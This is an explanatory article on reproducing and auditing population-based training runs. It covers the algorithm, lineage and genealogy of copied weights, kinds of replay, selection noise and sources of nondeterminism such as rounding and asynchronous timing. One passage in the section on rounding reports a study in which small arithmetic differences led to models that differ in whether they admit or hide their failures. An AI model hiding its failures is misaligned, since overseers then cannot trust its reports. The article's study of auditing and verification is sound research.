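# Reproducing and Auditing Population-Based Training Runs

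## How population-based training works and what it means to reproduce a run

Population-based training (PBT) trains several copies of a neural network in parallel and periodically overwrites the weaker copies with altered versions of the stronger ones. Researchers at DeepMind introduced it in 2017 as a way to choose hyperparameters, the settings that govern training. One example is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Other teams have since applied the method to speech recognition and image classification, and Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, applied it to language models that learn reasoning and tool use from rewards.

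Good hyperparameters are hard to find, partly because the best value often changes during training. Finding them then means choosing a schedule with a setting for each of T steps, and the number of possible schedules grows exponentially with T. Most teams instead use a constant value or a simple rule, such as a learning rate that decays over time. PBT searches for a schedule while the models train, and it finishes in about the time of a single run. However, the final model has a complicated history, because its weights have usually moved between several copies of the model, and each move depended on a comparison of scores that might have turned out differently.

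### The algorithm

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard et al., 2017) starts with a population of N members. Each member is a slot that holds weights θ, hyperparameters h, a latest score p and a step count t. The weights and hyperparameters start out random. Every member then runs the same loop of five operations.

The loop begins with *step*, which updates the weights once under the current hyperparameters, written θ ← step(θ | h). This is ordinary gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Next, *eval* measures the model's performance. Jaderberg and colleagues used the mean reward over the last ten episodes for game-playing agents, and BLEU, a standard score of translation quality, on held-out sentences for translation models.

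A test called *ready* then checks whether the member has trained long enough since its last change for the comparison to be meaningful. If it hasn't, the member goes back to *step*. In the translation experiments, a member became ready every 2,000 steps.

If a member is ready, the *exploit* step compares it with the rest of the population and determines whether it keeps its current weights. One method is truncation selection, in which a member in the bottom 20% copies the weights and hyperparameters of a member drawn at random from the top 20%. In a binary tournament, the member draws one rival and copies it if the rival's score is better. A more cautious version copies the rival only if a statistical test on the last ten rewards of each finds a significant difference.

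If *exploit* has changed a member's weights, *explore* changes the copied hyperparameters, either by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2 at random or by drawing new values from the original range. The member then evaluates its new model, writes its state to a store that all members can read, and resumes training. At the end, the algorithm returns the weights with the highest score in the population.

In the original design, no central process coordinates the members. Each member reads the shared store whenever it is ready, so what it reads depends on how fast the others have been running. There are also synchronous versions, in which every member waits for the slowest one before any copying takes place.

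Later work uses terms closer to biology. A member's fitness is its score from *eval*. In a selection event, a recipient replaces its weights with a copy of a donor's, and a mutation is a random change to a member's hyperparameters. Xu and colleagues also copy the optimiser state, meaning the running averages that many optimisers keep from past gradients. They allow members that lag only moderately to mutate without copying. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) treats the process as continuous training interrupted by jumps. Chance plays a larger part in this version because any member may undergo a jump and the donor is drawn at random, with fitter members more likely to be chosen.

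### Fitness is not the training loss

Population-based training uses two objectives. Gradient descent minimises a loss that must be differentiable, while selection maximises the fitness Q, which can be any measurable quantity. The loss and Q should be correlated, but they need not be the same.

Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate population-based training with a toy problem. The true objective is Q(θ) = 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²), which peaks at 1.2 when both weights are zero. The optimiser has no access to this formula and can only follow a surrogate, 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²), in which the hyperparameters h₀ and h₁ set how much each weight counts. Two workers start from θ = (0.9, 0.9), one with h = (1, 0) and the other with h = (0, 1). Without copying, each worker drives one weight to zero and leaves the other at 0.9, so both end near 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. If the weaker worker instead copies the stronger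 one's solution every four iterations and then slightly perturbs its update direction, the pair reaches the optimum, with most of the improvement coming from the copying.

Selection influences what the model learns separately from the gradient updates. A trait that raises the evaluation score can spread through a population even if the gradient updates didn't optimize for it, and an auditor can't tell why it spread from the loss curves alone.

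### Random search and the hand-tuned run

Random search also trains N models in parallel with randomly drawn hyperparameters, but the runs exchange nothing, and the team keeps the best model. That model has one set of initial weights and one configuration, and its log is a complete record of its training. In hand tuning, a person trains a model, looks at the result, changes the settings and retrains from scratch. This can take many times as long, but the last run uses settings that somebody wrote down before it began.

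A PBT run's training schedule is known only after the run, and it reflects what selection favoured along the way. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, show how selection can produce a poor schedule on ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark. A well-known hand-tuned schedule raises the learning rate over the first five passes through the data, holds it constant, and then divides it by ten at passes 30, 60 and 80. Cutting the rate immediately improves accuracy, so PBT cut it almost from the start. Networks trained on PBT's schedules averaged 71.7% accuracy on the test set, against 76.6% for the hand-tuned schedule. To address this, they used a fitness measure that rewards fast improvement as well as current accuracy.

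### A member is not a lineage

A member's number does not identify a lineage, because weights move between slots. Suppose three members train for 3,000 steps, and at steps 1,000 and 2,000 the weakest member copies the strongest and multiplies the learning rate by 0.8 or 1.2. The table gives each member's learning rate during each segment and its fitness at the end of that segment.

| Member | Steps 0–1,000 | Steps 1,000–2,000 | Steps 2,000–3,000 |
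|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rate 0.10, fitness 0.61 | rate 0.10, fitness 0.64 | rate 0.10, fitness 0.69 |
| 2 | rate 0.05, fitness 0.55 | rate 0.05, fitness 0.60 | copy of member 3: rate 0.096, fitness 0.78 |
| 3 | rate 0.02, fitness 0.48 | copy of member 1: rate 0.08, fitness 0.70 | rate 0.08, fitness 0.75 |

The best final model is in slot 2. Its lineage is the chain of training segments and copying events that leads to it from an initial model. This chain runs through member 1 at a learning rate of 0.10, then member 3 at 0.08, then member 2 at 0.096. The log of member 2 shows a rate of 0.05 for the first 2,000 steps, but the final model never trained at that rate.

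The genealogy records the descent of the whole population and here has nine segments. Three lie on the winner's lineage, three belong to its surviving relatives, and three died out when a copy replaced them. After only two selection events, all three final models descend from the initial weights of member 1.

Discarded models still affect the result. Member 2 received the copy at step 2,000 because its old model had the lowest score, 0.60. With a score of 0.65, it would have kept its weights, and member 1, at 0.64, would have received the copy instead. A lineage therefore shows where the weights came from, but explaining why a copy happened also requires the discarded models' scores. Discarded models can also pass on their hyperparameter values directly. In Xu and colleagues' version, the recipient takes all of the donor's weights, but for each hyperparameter it keeps its own old value or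 adopts the donor's with equal probability, before any mutation.

### Five meanings of "reproduce"

A checkpoint is a saved training state. It contains the weights and, if training is to resume faithfully, the optimiser state, the random-number state and the position in the data. A seed is the number that starts a pseudo-random generator, and the same seed gives the same sequence of draws. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case for frontier AI as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

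A claim in a safety case that a training run is "reproducible" could mean any of five things, and evidence for one may provide little support for another.

| Sense | What one does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | Re-run the whole population so that every weight and every decision comes out identical | Was the record true? |
| Lineage replay | Re-execute only the segments that lead to one final model, imposing the logged copying decisions | Can someone rebuild this model? |
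| Schedule replay | Train one fresh model with the hyperparameter schedule of a lineage | Was the schedule enough? |
| Repeat run | Run the whole procedure again with new seeds and compare the distribution of outcomes | Is the method reliable? |
| Counterfactual replay | Restart from an archived state with new seeds or one altered decision, and count how often an outcome recurs | Which event mattered? |

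Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) note in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* that many evolutionary programs produce identical runs from the same seed, so researchers can rerun them with more logging. Populations of neural networks are harder to replay exactly because small numerical differences and the timing of copies can change a selection decision.

A verifier can still test the record piece by piece. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a few optimiser steps from a known checkpoint, on known batches of data, are reproducible up to floating-point rounding. The trainer commits to a cryptographic fingerprint of each epoch's checkpoints. The verifier then picks k segments at random, re-executes them and compares the end weights. If a share s of the segments is fabricated, the probability of catching one or more is at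 least 1 − (1 − s)^k. With a tenth of the run fabricated and 20 segments checked, this lower bound is about 88%. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes similar partial re-running at a data centre that both sides trust.

Nguyen and colleagues tested single runs of small networks, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. In a population, the verifier would also have to check each point where one model copies another's weights. The verifier can easily compare files to confirm that the recipient's first weights match the donor's last ones. Checking that the logged fitness scores are the models' real scores is harder, since evaluations are often noisy.

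Lineage replay takes much less compute than re-running everything, because the decisions are already in the log and the discarded workers don't have to be trained again. In the example above, it runs three of the nine segments. According to Dalibard and Jaderberg, one ImageNet training run takes about 4 core-days on Google's TPU chips, and a 50-worker experiment takes 200. Li, Dalibard and colleagues (2019) built lineage replay into the training service described in *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training*. The software traces a final model back to its first ancestor and runs the segments in order. They wanted to retrain on slightly different data, which produces a new model with the old one's training history.

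In plain PBT every model has a single parent, so lineage replay and schedule replay pass through the same hyperparameters in the same order. A lineage replay also keeps the original initial weights and, as far as possible, the original random draws and data order, while a schedule replay uses new ones. Some users want only the schedule. *Population Based Augmentation* (2019), for instance, discarded the trained models and used the schedule to train larger ones.

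Whether replaying the schedule is enough to reproduce a result depends on the task. In *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025) trained new networks using the best schedules from a variant of PBT. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the replays reached 73.4% accuracy, compared with 73.0% for the original runs. On Humanoid, where a simulated body learns to move by reinforcement learning, the typical score fell from 9,272 to 6,939, and the middle half of the replays ranged from 4,372 to 8,887.

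The missing weight copies probably do not explain the whole loss, because ASHA, a search method that does not copy weights between runs, also fell from 8,241 to 6,197 in the same test. Part of a winner's score is presumably luck, since any method that keeps the best of many noisy runs will favor lucky ones. A schedule's final settings are also a poor substitute for the full schedule. In *Population Based Training for Data Augmentation and Regularization in Speech Recognition* (2020), a model trained throughout on PBT's final data-augmentation settings did much worse than both the PBT run and the ordinary baseline.

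Repeat runs take a lot of compute, and published studies include few of them: Jaderberg and colleagues ran three per condition in their Atari experiments, Dalibard and Jaderberg ran five on ImageNet, and Chebykin and colleagues ran eight. A large population does not make up for this. Its members copy from one another, so a population of 50 is closer to one observation of the method than to 50. Each run also produces different models, so a good average across runs does not show that the particular model a company deploys is good.

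Counterfactual replay comes from evolutionary biology. Ferguson and Lalejini restart a population from snapshots at several points in its history, using new seeds each time, and record the share of restarts in which the outcome of interest appears. If the share jumps between two neighbouring snapshots, something in that interval made the outcome more likely. To separate the possible causes, a researcher can change one thing in the starting state, which they call an engineered replay. For the three members above, a researcher would restart many times from step 1,000, half the time with the copy from member 1 to member 3 and half the time without it. This requires the state of every member at step 1,000, because later selection events depend on the other members too. An archive that holds only the winner's ancestors is enough for a lineage replay but not for this experiment.

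## DeepMind's 2017 experiments and the first family trees

Jaderberg and colleagues tried population-based training on three sets of video games, on machine translation and on image generation. On average, the populations beat equally large sets of separate runs in every case. The team also drew the family trees of two populations. In each, every final model descended from a single initial model. Whether such a tree explains why a final model won depends on how the members were compared and how often chance decided the comparison.

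### Five kinds of task

The game-playing agents learned from rewards. On DeepMind Lab, a collection of 3D levels such as mazes, the team trained an agent called UNREAL. On Atari it trained Feudal Networks, in which one part of the network sets goals for another, and on StarCraft II a simpler agent called A3C. In each case, the team compared the best agents from population-based training with the best from a random search that used the same number of workers and training steps.

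The English-to-German translation models were Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. The image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which pair a generator that produces images with a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. The Inception score uses an image classifier to rate the generator's output. Both experiments had demanding baselines. The translation baseline used settings from extensive hand tuning and automated search, and the GAN baseline used the best of many learning-rate schedules.

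| Task | Population | Measure | Baseline | PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 levels | 40 | % of human score | 93 | 106 |
| Atari, 4 games | 80 | % of human score | 147 | 181 |
| StarCraft II, 6 mini-games | 30 | % of human score | 36 | 39 |
| English–German translation | 32 | BLEU, test set | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation (CIFAR-10) | 45 | Inception score | 6.45 | 6.89 |

PBT's gains over random search were uneven. On DeepMind Lab, it did better on 12 levels, tied on one and did slightly worse on two. One of the larger improvements, from 114.2 to 149.4, came on a maze level where the agent has to remember where the goal is. During that run, PBT gradually raised the unroll length, the number of steps over which it trains the agent's memory. On a StarCraft II task of collecting minerals and gas, the two methods scored almost exactly the same.

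Selecting on a score can also inflate that score. The translation experiment selected on validation-set BLEU, where the gain was 0.52 points, compared with 0.35 on the test set. To guard against this, the GAN experiment selected on a variant of the Inception score that takes less compute and reported the standard one. The gain carried over in full, at 0.41 on the variant and 0.44 on the standard score.

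Population size also mattered on Atari, where the team compared populations of 10, 20, 40 and 80. With 10 members, PBT did worse than random search on two of the four games, Amidar and Ms Pacman. With 20 or more it did better on all four, and with 80 it scored 9,001 points on Ms Pacman, against 6,506 for random search. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute the weak results of small populations to the algorithm being greedy. It copies whichever members score best at the time, so a small population soon runs out of alternatives.

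In a talk that December, Jaderberg and colleagues listed a less greedy use of the population as future work. How to achieve this is still an open problem. Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *To be greedy, or not to be*, compared five variants of PBT and found that none did best both on tasks where chasing short-term gains helps and on tasks where it hurts.

### Copying weights, copying settings, or both

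Jaderberg and colleagues ran two reduced versions of PBT on four DeepMind Lab levels, with populations of 20, to separate the effects of copying weights and copying hyperparameters. In one version, members copied and mutated hyperparameters but kept their own weights. In the other, members copied weights but kept their initial hyperparameters.

| Level | Random search | Hyperparameters only | Weights only | Both |
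|---|---|---|---|---|
| lt_horse_shoe_color | 77.4 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 87.5 |
| nav_maze_random_goal_01 | 82.2 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |
| emstm_watermaze | 27.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| emstm_non_match | 42.6 | 14.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |

On the horseshoe level, copying only the weights or only the settings did much worse than copying neither, but copying both beat random search by ten points. Adding the two separate effects would give a large loss instead. A plausible reason for the gain is that weights and settings have to match. A low learning rate that suits a nearly finished model will hold back a weak one, and good weights can deteriorate when trained with a bad learning rate.

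The other levels show different patterns. On the water maze, each kind of copying helped on its own, and on the non-match level, copying weights alone did slightly better than copying both. Jaderberg and colleagues report some overall benefit from copying weights alone, but that depends on the averaging method. The mean of the four scores is 55.3, slightly below random search's 57.5, while the mean of the four ratios to random search is about 1.05. The table also gives no measure of spread, so small differences may be noise. The horseshoe result is large enough to take more seriously, but it comes from only one level.

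### Two ways to choose whom to copy

For reinforcement learning, the team considered two selection rules. Both use the rewards from an agent's last ten episodes, where an episode is one complete attempt at the task.

T-test selection, the cautious rule that requires a significant difference, uses Welch's t-test. The test divides the difference between the two agents' mean rewards by its estimated standard error:

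t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/10 + s₂²/10)

Here x̄ is the mean of an agent's ten rewards and s² is their variance. Unlike the simplest t-test, Welch's version allows one agent's rewards to vary more than the other's.

Truncation selection, where the bottom 20% copy from the top 20%, doesn't test whether the difference in performance is real. The Atari experiments used this rule, and the translation experiment used the t-test.

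The two rules lead to different errors. Jaderberg and colleagues do not state their significance level, but if it was 5%, one-sided, the test would detect a rival that is truly better by half the standard deviation of single-episode scores just under 30% of the time. The agent would therefore usually miss a worthwhile copy, but it would copy a rival that is worse by the same amount less than 1% of the time. Truncation selection misses fewer opportunities, but it always replaces the bottom fifth, even when all the members are equally good and the ranking is only noise.

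### How often noise picks the worse model

A short calculation gives the chance that the worse of two members scores higher. Let the better one's true mean reward exceed the other's by δ, let single episodes have standard deviation σ for both, and let each play n independent episodes. Each average then has variance σ²/n, so the difference between the averages has mean δ and variance 2σ²/n. If that difference is roughly normal, the worse member comes out ahead with probability

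P(wrong order) = Φ(−δ√n / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With a true gap of half a standard deviation and ten episodes, this is Φ(−1.12), or about 13%.

| True gap δ | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 41% | 31% | 5% |
| 0.25σ | 29% | 11% | below 0.01% |
| 0.5σ | 13% | 0.6% | below 0.01% |
| 1σ | 1.3% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

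This is the error rate of a binary tournament, where the member with the higher average wins. The formula doesn't apply directly to truncation selection, which compares a member with the whole population. When members differ widely, the bottom and top fifths are usually far apart, and serious mistakes are rare. Late in a run, however, many members are recent copies of each other, so the true gaps are small and the first row of the table is probably more accurate.

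The calculation is also somewhat idealised. Jaderberg and colleagues took the ten rewards from training itself, where the weights changed between episodes, so part of the score came from slightly older versions of the agent. Game rewards can also be far from normally distributed.

Language models have the same problem when their validation sets are small. One of the benchmarks Xu and colleagues used, AppWorld, has models write code to complete everyday tasks, and its validation set contained 55 tasks. If a model solves half of them with one attempt at each, its score has a standard error of up to 6.7 percentage points. Xu and colleagues' method therefore replaces a member only if it is in the bottom quarter and trails its best peer by more than a fixed margin.

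### Luck in exploration

Unlike luck in evaluation, luck during training can improve the model. For instance, an agent may stumble on a reward that others have not found and learn how to reach it again. Jaderberg and colleagues count this as a strength of PBT because copying quickly spreads the weights of agents that were "lucky in environment exploration", so the whole population benefits.

In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025), Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues isolated this effect with simulated robots. They gave 32 agents the same fixed hyperparameters and let them copy only weights. This removed the mismatch between weights and hyperparameters that may have hurt the weights-only runs in 2017. Each fitness score was an average over 512 episodes, so evaluation noise can have had very little effect. The control was 32 agents that trained independently.

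Copying improved results on two tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, even though there was nothing to tune. Doulazmi and colleagues conclude that a "non-negligible share" of the gains from population methods comes from exploration luck. But copying could also make the population perform worse than the independent runs. They attribute this to a loss of diversity, because once most agents are near-copies of an early leader, few remain that might find something better.

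Their full comparison, which included hyperparameter tuning, also qualifies the 2017 gains. PBT led random search on three of five tasks after 50 million steps but trailed on four after a billion, when it scored 3,870 on Walker2D against random search's 7,005. PBT's advantage over random search may therefore depend on when the comparison ends.

Exploration luck is a harder problem for reproducing a run than evaluation noise. Using more episodes per evaluation will make the ranking more reliable, but it will not make a rare discovery happen again. A repeat run with new seeds may never produce the agent whose weights spread through the original population.

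### The published trees

Jaderberg and colleagues published one tree for the GAN experiment and one for Atari. In an accompanying blog post, they identify the Atari tree as a population playing Ms Pacman. Pink dots mark the initial models and blue dots the final ones. Each line follows a model through training, a fork marks a copy, and the line's colour shows the model's performance.

In both trees, all the blue dots trace back to one pink dot. The other initial models had no descendants at the end, though some of their lines lasted a long time and grew sizeable before dying out. Jaderberg and colleagues take these long-lasting lines as a sign that the search maintained several promising solutions before settling on one.

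The team also plotted how the hyperparameters changed along the lineages of final models. In the translation run, the learning rate started low, jumped by three orders of magnitude and then decayed roughly exponentially, much like the hand-designed schedule. Dropout, the share of a network's units that training switches off at random, rose almost tenfold, fell back to its starting value and then slowly climbed again. Few people would think to try such a schedule. The plot shows that the final model trained under it, but not whether the early rise and fall helped.

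In the GAN tree, nearly every model improved on its parent, but in the Atari tree, some copies scored far below their parents after a mutation, even late in training. Jaderberg and colleagues suggest that this reflects the instability of reinforcement learning. The size of the mutations probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because the GAN runs doubled or halved their learning rates, while the standard change for the game-playing agents was only 20%.

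Some of the drops may also come from measurement noise. A donor is in the top fifth partly because of luck in its last ten episodes, which its copy will not inherit. If all members were equally good, the donors' averages would overstate their true ability by about 1.4 standard errors, which for ten episodes is 0.44σ. Their copies would then seem to get worse by that amount with no change in ability. This could explain many modest drops, but not a collapse to a small fraction of the parent's score.

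### Why one ancestor takes over

Each copy has only one parent, so a line cannot return once its last descendant disappears, and the number of surviving lines never rises. If copying between lines continues for long enough, only one will remain.

Repeated copying eventually leaves the whole population descended from one member, even when no model is better than any other. Suppose that in each copying event, one random member of a population of N equally good models copies another random member. If we trace the final members' ancestry back until k separate lines remain, the next event back merges two of these lines if its donor and recipient both lie on them, which has probability k(k − 1)/(N(N − 1)). The average wait for a merger is therefore N(N − 1)/(k(k − 1)) events. Summing these waits from k = N down to k = 2 gives an average of (N − 1)² events back to a single common ancestor.

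For the GAN population of 45, the formula gives 1,936 copies. The run had about 200 rounds of comparison, and truncation selection would replace nine members in each, for a total of about 1,800. Chance alone could have brought this population close to a single ancestor. Truncation selection speeds up the process because it draws all donors from a small group, and so do real differences in quality. For an Atari population of 80, the formula gives 6,241 copies, while the reported settings allow for roughly 400 to 4,000. If the published tree comes from a population of that size, lasting differences in fitness probably played a larger part.

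The same effect occurs in particle filters, which track a hidden quantity, such as a vehicle's position, by keeping N guesses and repeatedly copying the ones that fit the latest observations. In *Path storage in the particle filter* (2013), Jacob, Murray and Rubenthaler proved that the average number of steps back to the common ancestor of all the guesses is at most a constant times N log N. The proof assumes that no guess fits an observation overwhelmingly better than another. According to *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems* (2018), the average grows in proportion to N when only a fixed number of the final guesses are traced.

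Neither result depends on the length of the run. Jacob and colleagues divide the tree into a trunk, the single line of ancestors that all the final guesses share, and a crown, the branches after that line splits. A longer run has a longer trunk and a crown of about the same size. The bound also holds when every guess is equally good, provided that each new guess draws its parent independently at random, so random copying alone is enough to leave a single ancestor. If every guess instead has exactly one child, the lines never merge.

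PBT copies only part of its population at a time, so the constants differ, but its trees have the same shape. Fifty final models that share a trunk have the same early history, so comparing them can't show how a different early history would have turned out. The lines that died out contain that evidence, if anyone saved them.

### From descent to cause

If every agent in the final Ms Pacman population has the same habit, such as waiting in one corner of the maze, they may have inherited it from the common ancestor shown in the tree. But because they all train on the same game, each may instead have learned it after their lines separated. The tree alone can't distinguish these cases. With saved checkpoints, a researcher could check whether the common ancestor already waited in the corner and, if not, find where on each line the habit first appeared.

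Even if the habit did come from the ancestor, its effect on selection remains uncertain. A copy transfers the whole network, so a useless or mildly harmful habit can spread along with a useful skill, which geneticists call hitchhiking. The habit may also have spread because its carrier happened to have ten good episodes just before a comparison. In either case, the tree would look the same as if waiting in the corner had earned the points.

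If the ancestor's recorded scores were well above its rivals' over many evaluations, a lucky ranking is an unlikely explanation. Hitchhiking is harder to rule out because the same models had both the habit and the skill at the same times, so their effects can't be separated using the scores alone. That requires a counterfactual replay with the habit removed or the copy blocked.

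## What a random seed fixes in a population and what it leaves open

Rerunning a population with one copy blocked shows that copy's effect only if nothing else changes. Researchers usually try to ensure this by reusing the random seed. In a single learner, the seed fixes the program's random choices but not the rounding errors in its arithmetic. In an asynchronous population, it also doesn't fix the order in which scores arrive, and a one-second delay can change which initial model becomes the ancestor of all the final ones.

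### What the seed controls in one learner

A training program uses random numbers to set the initial weights, shuffle the data and choose which units dropout switches off. In reinforcement learning, random numbers also affect which actions the agent tries and which situations the environment presents. These numbers often come from several generators. The code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, sets separate seeds for Python, NumPy and PyTorch, and a simulated environment may need its own.

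In the fine-tuning experiments of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the seed controlled only the order of the data and the starting values of some small matrices added to the model. Changing it still moved the scores by roughly twice the usual error bar, which reflects only the limited number of test questions.

Reusing a seed does not guarantee the same model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a rebuild of a published pretraining run that recovered its exact initial weights and data order. A second copy of a 150-million-parameter model was then trained with the same seed, code and settings. The two copies ended up 1.12 apart on the paper's distance scale, compared with 1.41 for models with different seeds, so sharing a seed removed only about a fifth of the distance. The paper attributes the rest to nondeterminism in the GPUs used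 for training.

### Why the order of addition matters

A computer stores a limited number of digits, so it rounds after each addition. The bfloat16 format, common in language-model training, keeps eight binary digits, and between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. The sum 256 + 1 therefore rounds back to 256, and the result of a longer sum depends on where the brackets go:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

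Chips usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which reduces the errors but does not remove them. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He added eight numbers, whose exact total is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results.

A GPU splits long sums among many cores. In an atomic addition, each core adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order can change from run to run. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large language model, atomic addition is a common source of nondeterminism in training. A model rarely needs atomic additions when it only generates text, and He found that repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave identical bits.

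Generated text can still vary with the batch, the group of requests a server processes together. The server runs each operation with a small GPU program called a kernel, and kernels often split their sums differently for small and large batches. The answer to one request can then depend on how busy the server is. A kernel is batch-invariant if its result for one request doesn't depend on the other requests in the batch.

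Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 1,000 times. The temperature was zero, so the model always chose its most probable token and the seed played no part. The model still produced 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

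### When rounding changes what a model learns

In reinforcement learning, these differences feed back into training. A language model first generates rollouts, which are complete attempts at a task. The training software then recomputes the probability of each token, often with different kernels from those used to generate it.

In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch over 100 training steps on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With standard software, the recomputed probability matched the original bit for bit on between 1.0% and 47.7% of tokens, depending on the step. It matched on every token with their own system, which stops the batch from influencing the choice of kernel and uses the same kernels for generation and training.

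For each of three models, they also replayed 512 seeded rollouts on school mathematics problems in different batches, and every replay was bit-identical to the original. Generation was 8% to 16% slower than with standard settings.

Matching the two calculations can also keep training stable. In a test that often makes low-precision training collapse, the standard run's average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436, while the matched run's reached 0.843. Thinking Machines Lab saw a similar collapse and prevented it either by matching the calculations or by correcting for the mismatch.

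Rounding can affect whether a model admits its failures. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the seed and the total batch stayed fixed, and only the way the training software divided the batch into smaller pieces changed. This division would make no difference in exact arithmetic, but it led to models that differed in how they reported failure. Five repeats with the same division were identical bit for bit.

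The researchers also restarted training from a state saved at step 150, with the same data order but new randomness in later rollouts, and the models' reporting still diverged. A bit-exact repeat of such a run would reproduce the same reporting behaviour, so it could not show how often the method produces a model that hides its failures.

### One second in an asynchronous population

Suppose members A, B and C of an asynchronous population use binary tournaments. Two runs use exact arithmetic, the same seeds and the same choice of rivals. The only difference is that B's new score of 0.65 reaches the shared store at 9:59:59 in one run and at 10:00:01 in the other, perhaps because the network was busy. Until the new score arrives, the store shows B's previous score, 0.60.

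| Time | Comparison | Score arrives at 9:59:59 | Score arrives at 10:00:01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | A, at 0.62, draws B | A sees 0.65 and copies B | A sees 0.60 and keeps its weights |
| 10:10:00 | C, at 0.58, draws A | C sees 0.66 and copies A | C sees 0.70 and copies A |
| 10:15:00 | B, at 0.67, draws A | B sees 0.66 and keeps its weights | B sees 0.70 and copies A |
| Afterwards | Common ancestor | B's initial model | A's initial model |

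If B's score arrives early, A discards a model that would have become the best of the three, but if the score arrives late, that model survives and takes over the population. Both runs follow the rules, and their seed logs would be identical.

Such flips need not be rare. Suppose each member posts a score every ten minutes, and the time between reading a rival's score and the rival's nearest post shifts by one second from run to run. The order of the read and the post will then change in about one comparison in 600. If a fifth of these changes alter the decision, a run with 2,000 comparisons has about a 49% chance of at least one different copy. The true figure is probably higher, because delays accumulate during a run. Truncation selection also uses the scores of the whole population, so the timing of more posts can affect each decision.

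Even if every score arrives on time, rounding can also flip the comparison between two close scores, so a difference in the last digit may cause the run to replace a whole network. Small errors do not affect the decision when the scores are far apart.

*The Price of an Explanation* (2026) measured a related effect in an evolutionary search that relies on a language model. Eight runs on 120 tasks used the same search seed and initial samples, but the provider's model did not always give the same responses. As a result, 23 tasks received different scores in different runs, and the number solved under the strictest marking ranged from 58 to 64. Part of this variation affected whole runs, so averaging repeats from the same run would not remove it.

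### Separate random streams

The example assumed that both runs choose the same rivals, which might not happen if all the members share one generator. When A copies B, it uses an extra random number to mutate its learning rate. Every later draw then shifts by one place, so other members may get different rivals or mutations.

Separate random streams prevent an extra mutation in A from changing C's draws. The program can compute a new seed for each decision from the run's seed, the member's number, the generation and the decision's purpose, such as choosing a rival. This takes almost no computing time, but the programmer has to find every random choice, including those inside software libraries.

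The program also needs a rule for handling the random state when one model is copied to another. If the recipient inherits the donor's random state, both models may see the same data in the same order, which reduces the variety in the population. Giving the recipient a new random stream avoids that, but a replay of the lineage must then switch streams at the same point.

Separate streams also make counterfactual replays more precise. If two continuations use the same draws wherever possible, much of the random variation affects both equally and cancels out in the comparison. However, separate streams don't control when B's score arrives.

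### Waiting for the other members

In a synchronous population, all copying decisions use the same set of scores, so the order in which the scores arrive doesn't matter. In a binary tournament, one member may be both a donor and a recipient, so the program must also save all weights before it overwrites any.

Waiting for every member to finish each generation slows the run. Suppose each of 40 members takes ten minutes per generation on average, with a standard deviation of one minute. If the times are independent and normally distributed, the slowest member will take about 12.2 minutes on average, making the run 22% longer. If a member crashes, the others have to wait until it restarts or the program drops it.

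Jaderberg and colleagues, in the appendix to their 2017 paper, suggest a compromise for cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. Members train at their own speed for a fixed number of steps, and copying begins once all of them, or a large fraction, have finished. In the example above, waiting for 36 of the 40 would take about 11.2 minutes. But which 36 finish first depends on timing, so the run is less reproducible than if it waited for all 40. Xu and colleagues' 2026 system for language models has its own rules for clocks and crashes.

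A single accelerator, such as a GPU, can train the whole population as one computation if the models are small enough. The members advance together and don't need to communicate over a network. Memory is the main limit. In a common setup, each parameter needs about 16 bytes for its weight, gradient and optimiser state, so 40 members on an 80-gigabyte chip could have at most 125 million parameters each, before counting memory for intermediate results. Settings that change the size of the computation, such as the unroll length in DeepMind's maze experiments, are also harder to vary.

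Training the population together can also make a later lineage replay less exact. If a researcher retrains only the winner's ancestors, the computation is smaller and the chip may add the numbers in a different order. *ScaleRLT* (2026) showed this for rollouts from a type of language model that reuses its layers. In all 167 test configurations, a replay with the original batches, schedule and kernels recovered the exact token probabilities. Replaying a response alone never recovered them if the response had originally shared a batch. An exact lineage replay may therefore have to run dummy computations in place of the discarded models, which would use up much of the compute saved by retraining only the ancestors.

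### The cost of exact arithmetic

Even a perfectly synchronous population needs deterministic arithmetic for an exact replay, and this can slow computation. Thinking Machines Lab used batch-invariant kernels to make a language model's output deterministic. Generating 1,000 short responses with an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the lab's first version, and 42 seconds after an improvement.

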